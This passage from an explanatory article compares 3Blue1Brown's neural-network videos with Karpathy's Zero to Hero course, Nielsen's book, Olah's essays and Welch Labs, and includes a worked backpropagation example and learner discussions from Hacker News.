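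Yoder turned the work into an article in 2025, which got a mixed reception on Hacker News under lawrenceyan's post *Language Models Pack Billions of Concepts into 12k Dimensions*. The commenter cgadski objected that the article ignored existing mathematics on spherical codes and seemed to extrapolate wildly from tiny cases. Both objections concern Yoder's method, which the estimate above doesn't rely on. Another commenter, yorwba, made a criticism that is also relevant to chapter 7. Yorwba argued that many ideas are related, and that a model has to preserve how close they are to one another, which is harder than keeping unrelated ideas apart. On this view, Yoder was too optimistic in concluding that current models have ample room for human knowledge.

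Interference between concepts depends more on the number of dimensions than on the number of concepts. A post on the forum LessWrong, *how much superposition is there*, estimates that 10 trillion concepts in 8,192 dimensions would interfere with one another far less than 100,000 concepts in 768. Sanderson's choice of 100 dimensions was therefore unlucky. He cites the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma, which tends to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions, according to *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors* (Luisto, 2025).

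Luisto also measured the embeddings of real models. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 768 dimensions, the cosine similarity of two tokens' embeddings (their dot product after scaling both to length 1) averages 0.27, which corresponds to an angle of about 74 degrees. That is well outside Sanderson's range, but it doesn't refute him because, as Luisto notes, a token's embedding may be a mixture of many nearly perpendicular directions instead of one of them.

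Storing ideas is of little use unless the next layer can read them. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) proved that a layer can hold exponentially many features, each readable by a dot product, if only a few are active at once. If k are active, the number of dimensions needed grows roughly with k², because small overlaps between features add up. When the features' directions are 85 degrees apart, each active feature can add as much as 0.087 to the reading of another, so twelve of them could produce a false signal as strong as a real one.

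## How the series compares with Karpathy, Olah and Welch Labs

Even where the series is technically correct, it leaves teaching the programming to others. A learner complained about this on Hacker News, in an undated reply to someone who had suggested 3Blue1Brown. The learner said the videos had explained roughly what a network does and made the usual comparison to finding the low point of a slope, but hadn't shown how to write a program that trains one. The learner asked "How do I actually change the values" of all those numbers, then later edited the comment to add that the last video, chapter 4, was "way closer" to the answer.

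### Changing one weight

The smallest network we can use to answer the question is a single unit with one input. Suppose the input is 0.5, the weight w is 1, the bias b is 0 and the right answer y is 1. The unit's sum is z = 1 × 0.5 + 0 = 0.5, and its output is a = σ(0.5) ≈ 0.622. With squared error, the cost is C = (0.622 − 1)² ≈ 0.143.

Sanderson and Pullen (2017), in *Backpropagation calculus*, the written version of chapter 4, split the effect of the weight on the cost into three rates. For this unit they are

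- ∂z/∂w = the input = 0.5
- ∂a/∂z = σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) ≈ 0.235
- ∂C/∂a = 2(a − y) ≈ −0.755

Their product, the gradient, is about −0.089. The minus sign means a larger weight would lower the cost. Gradient descent subtracts the gradient times the step size from the weight, so a step size of 1 moves the weight from 1 to 1 + 0.089 = 1.089. The output is then 0.633 and the cost is 0.135, slightly lower than before.

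In chapter 4, *Backpropagation calculus*, Sanderson derives the three rates in the formula and extends them to layers with several units, but he works no numerical example and shows no code. The rule for changing the weight comes from chapter 2, so viewers have to combine it with these rates themselves. Sanderson and Pullen explain that they stop there because a software library usually handles the implementation, and they think it matters more to be able to trace how one quantity affects another. That makes sense for people who will use a library, but it doesn't help someone who wants to write the training program.

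### The same step in code

Andrej Karpathy (2022) teaches the part missing from the series in *The spelled-out intro to neural networks and backpropagation*, the first lecture of a free video course. He starts from an empty notebook and writes a small program called micrograd, which stores each number with its gradient and the numbers it came from. Each operation has its own rule for passing gradients back. Addition copies the gradient to both inputs, while multiplication gives each input the gradient times the other input. The program sets the gradient of the cost to 1 and works backwards, reaching each number only after everything that depends on it.

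Karpathy's example unit uses tanh, a squashing function with outputs between −1 and 1, but he also adds exponentials and powers to the program, which are enough to build σ. For the unit above, the program would compute the values in this table from top to bottom and then the gradients from bottom to top:

| Step | Value | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| w | 1 | −0.0887 |
| z = 0.5w + b | 0.5 | −0.1774 |
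| −z | −0.5 | 0.1774 |
| e = exp(−z) | 0.6065 | 0.2926 |
| d = 1 + e | 1.6065 | 0.2926 |
| a = 1/d | 0.6225 | −0.7551 |
| C = (a − 1)² | 0.1425 | 1 |

The gradient in the top row comes from chapter 4's formula. One more line of code, the one the learner on Hacker News was missing, then subtracts the step size times this gradient from the weight.

Karpathy also leaves his own mistakes in the lecture. At first his program overwrites a gradient when a number is used twice, so for b = a + a it gives a slope of 1 instead of 2. He fixes this by adding up the contributions, just as chapter 4 adds up the effects along different paths. Later he forgets to reset the gradients to zero between steps. In the example above, this would make the second change to the weight 0.174 instead of 0.085, because the first gradient would still be in the total. His network, which has 41 weights and biases and only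 four training examples, learned anyway, but he warns that the same bug would probably have spoiled the training on a harder problem. Chapter 4 has no equivalent of this lesson, since the mistake is in the program's bookkeeping rather than the formulas.

For viewers who wanted code, Sanderson himself recommended Michael Nielsen's free online book *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* in his 2017 video descriptions. The book uses the same handwritten digits as the series and provides the program and data to download. In its second chapter, *How the backpropagation algorithm works*, Nielsen states the method as four equations, gives a short proof and implements them in Python. He tells readers who dislike mathematics that they can skip the chapter and treat backpropagation as a black box.

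Nielsen's notation is close to that of Sanderson's chapter 4, so it is easy to switch between them. However, Nielsen puts a factor of one half in front of the squared error, which could confuse a learner who checks the numbers, because it halves the gradient in the example to −0.044. A step of size 1 would then move the weight only to 1.044, and it would take a step of size 2 to reach 1.089.

### Karpathy's course

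Karpathy's full *Zero to Hero* course has eight lectures and lasts about fourteen and a half hours. He asks for solid Python and some introductory mathematics, such as derivatives. After micrograd, learners write a program that produces text one character at a time and improve it over several lectures. They examine why training deep networks is fragile, and in the fifth lecture they work out by hand the gradients a library would normally compute. In the seventh they build a small GPT, the kind of transformer behind ChatGPT. The eighth covers the tokenizer, the separate program that cuts text into tokens.

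The series has nothing comparable on tokenizers or on diagnosing a network that trains badly. Sanderson also barely discusses how the model records word order, one of the details that a viewer can skip but anyone writing a GPT has to settle. He does spend more time on what each step might be for.

Karpathy's course takes much longer to study than to watch. Song (2026), in *I Spent a Week Studying Karpathy's Zero to Hero*, found that following a two-hour lecture properly and reproducing the exercises took closer to ten hours. At that rate the whole course would take about 70 hours, while the 2017 3Blue1Brown chapters have a running time of 64 minutes. The programming blog Global Nerdy, in *Watch these videos if you want to learn about neural networks*, rated the programming difficulty of those chapters at 0 out of 5 and that of Karpathy's course at 3.5. Its ratings for mathematical difficulty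 were closer, at 1 to 3 for Sanderson and 3 for Karpathy.

Karpathy's first lecture has a large audience for a 146-minute video. It had 4,055,501 views by early September 2026, four years after its release, or about 83,000 a month. That is roughly a quarter of the recent monthly rate for 3Blue1Brown's chapter 1 and about half the average for chapter 6, although the chapter 6 average covers only its early months.

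Karpathy had published the program, *micrograd* (2020), more than two years before the lecture, and it had attracted modest interest. In a passage quoted by Willison (2024), he estimated that the video raised interest in the same code almost a hundredfold. The figure is rough, but he had published the code both with and without an explanation.

Karpathy has since gone further in the same direction with *microgpt*, a complete GPT, including its training, in 200 lines of Python without any libraries. He released it on 12 February 2026, according to Julio's *Demystifying AI*. Teachers have also adapted the first lecture. Mines Paris' *micrograd* (2026), a French course notebook, follows it step by step.

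### The January 2026 discussion

Karpathy's course reached 791 points on Hacker News in early January 2026. The comments show where learners get stuck and how some use 3Blue1Brown alongside the course. The commenter cube2222, who had used books, a university class and several online courses, called Karpathy's videos "by far the best". Another, canpan, knew matrices only from computer graphics but still found the small GPT understandable. However, 3abiton thought the explanations were sometimes too simple, and webdevver decided it was best to "leave this for the clever guys".

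A beginner, chronicler, could not follow even the first video and asked what to learn beforehand. _ea1k recommended 3Blue1Brown for going deep on the mathematics, and suggested skimming the lectures once and returning to them later if the networks themselves were the difficulty.

Sanderson's first two chapters might have helped with that trouble too, because he shows a whole network in chapter 1, before reaching the derivatives in chapter 4. Karpathy starts with derivatives, reaches a single neuron after 52 minutes and builds a network after an hour and 43 minutes. A beginner who doesn't know what a network is has to wait a long time to find out what the derivatives are for.

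HarHarVeryFunny made a related criticism of Karpathy's first lecture, calling it a strange place to start. The lecture explains how the PyTorch library finds gradients automatically, but many people use PyTorch without knowing this, just as most programmers use compilers without knowing how they work. The commenter added that users of older libraries wouldn't have needed the lecture, because those libraries combined ready-made derivatives for each building block. This overstates the difference, since Karpathy's micrograd library also has a ready-made rule for each operation and combines the rules in the same way. The main point still holds for people who only want to use a library, and it is similar to the reason Sanderson and Pullen gave for leaving out the code.

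The thread includes only people who chose to write, so it can't show how common chronicler's experience is.

### Olah and Distill

The descriptions of the 2017 chapters also recommend the blog of Chris Olah, a researcher who studies what happens inside neural networks, and Distill, an online journal of illustrated, often interactive articles on machine learning. 3Blue1Brown calls Olah's 2014 post on neural networks and topology particularly beautiful.

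The post describes each layer as moving and bending space. If a disc of blue points is surrounded by a ring of red ones, a layer with two inputs and two σ units can stretch and bend the plane but can't tear it, so the blue points stay enclosed and no straight line will separate the colours. (If the weights flatten the plane onto a line, the colours overlap.) With a third unit, the layer places the points in three dimensions, where it can lift the disc clear of the ring so that a flat plane can pass between them. This explains why a layer's width can matter, a question that chapter 1 leaves open when it gives the digit network two layers of 16 units.

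Chapter 1 mostly shows a network as units that light up. A post by surprisetalk, *Understanding Neural Network, Visually*, was about an animated digit reader that used a similar picture and reminded some readers of 3Blue1Brown. In February 2026, a commenter called anon291 objected that the animation showed the structure of the computation but not what it does, which is to transform a space and sort points into bins. Olah's post starts from that transformation. Another commenter, titzer, replied to anon291 that a picture can be useful even if it doesn't match the one in an expert's head.

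Smilkov, Carter and colleagues at Google thought that pictures of this kind could save novices some time. In *Direct-Manipulation Visualization of Deep Networks* (2017), they wrote that students struggle to picture the geometry behind equations, and that people usually acquire intuition by coding and training many networks. Their tool, TensorFlow Playground, was inspired by Olah's interactive essays, where readers can watch a simple network train, and Karpathy's earlier browser demonstrations. Users can change a small network's settings without writing code and immediately see whether it still learns. The researchers drew on their experience of teaching software engineers and did not test how much users learned.

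An essay on one idea is written for readers who already know roughly what a neural network is. Essays like these also can't replace a course, because the blog and the journal don't lead a beginner from one topic to the next.

### Welch Labs

Welch Labs, run by Stephen Welch, is the closest of these to 3Blue1Brown in form. Sanderson was already recommending two of its series in 2017. In one of them, *Neural Networks Demystified*, Welch codes a small network in Python that predicts a test score from hours of sleep and study. The series combined animation and code years before Karpathy's course. Welch's more recent films focus more on explanation.

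Welch's guest video for 3Blue1Brown, *But how do AI images and videos actually work?* (2025), came out on 25 July 2025 and lasts 37 minutes. It explains diffusion models, which start from pure noise and remove it step by step until an image appears. Welch compares this process to Brownian motion, the random jostling of particles in a fluid, run backwards in time.

To make the image match a text prompt, the model turns the text into vectors and uses attention to bring them into the process. It can also strengthen the prompt's influence. The network predicts the noise once without the prompt (u) and once with it (c), and the model then uses

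u + s(c − u), with s greater than 1,

which goes past the prediction with the prompt and further away from the one without it. Embeddings and attention are the subjects of chapters 5 and 6, so the video builds on the series and takes it into images, which Sanderson's own chapters on generative models don't cover.

Sharda had known about diffusion since watching an MIT lecture in 2023, and had pictured it simply as adding noise to training images and teaching a network to reverse the process. The day after the video's release, Sharda wrote in *How Diffusion Models Power AI Videos* (2025) that it had cleared up several things.

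### Rivals or successive stages

The explainers ask for different kinds of work and aim at different results:

| Explainer | What the learner does | Needed beforehand | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3Blue1Brown | Watches | School mathematics, calculus for chapter 4 | Explain how networks learn and how transformers work |
| Karpathy's course | Writes code along with the lectures | Python, basic calculus | Write and train a small language model |
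| Nielsen's book | Reads and runs code | Calculus, some Python | Train a digit reader and understand its equations |
| Olah and Distill | Reads, sometimes with interactive figures | The basic idea of a network | Understand one idea in depth |
| Welch Labs | Watches, with code in an early series | Varies by video | Understand a method and where it comes from |

For people who want to program, the series mostly serves as a first stage and Karpathy's course as the next. Global Nerdy tells newcomers to start with Sanderson and sends Python programmers to Karpathy. An anonymous twelve-week plan, *AI Course*, assigns Sanderson's first two chapters in weeks 1 and 2 and Karpathy's first lecture in week 3. Calvin University and the AI safety curricula also offer Karpathy's course as a further step, while 80,000 Hours mentions the series only under its entry for that course. The order makes sense because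 the early chapters explain what the program should do, and writing it exposes gaps in understanding that watching can hide.

Karpathy and Sanderson compete more directly for people who don't want to program. Karpathy divides his videos into a technical track (the course) and a general-audience track, which includes *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. In the January discussion, npalli recommended that video over the course for nearly everyone, since most people will only use a finished model. The video covers many of the same topics as Sanderson's short introduction and chapter 5, so someone who only wants to know how ChatGPT works has little reason to watch both.
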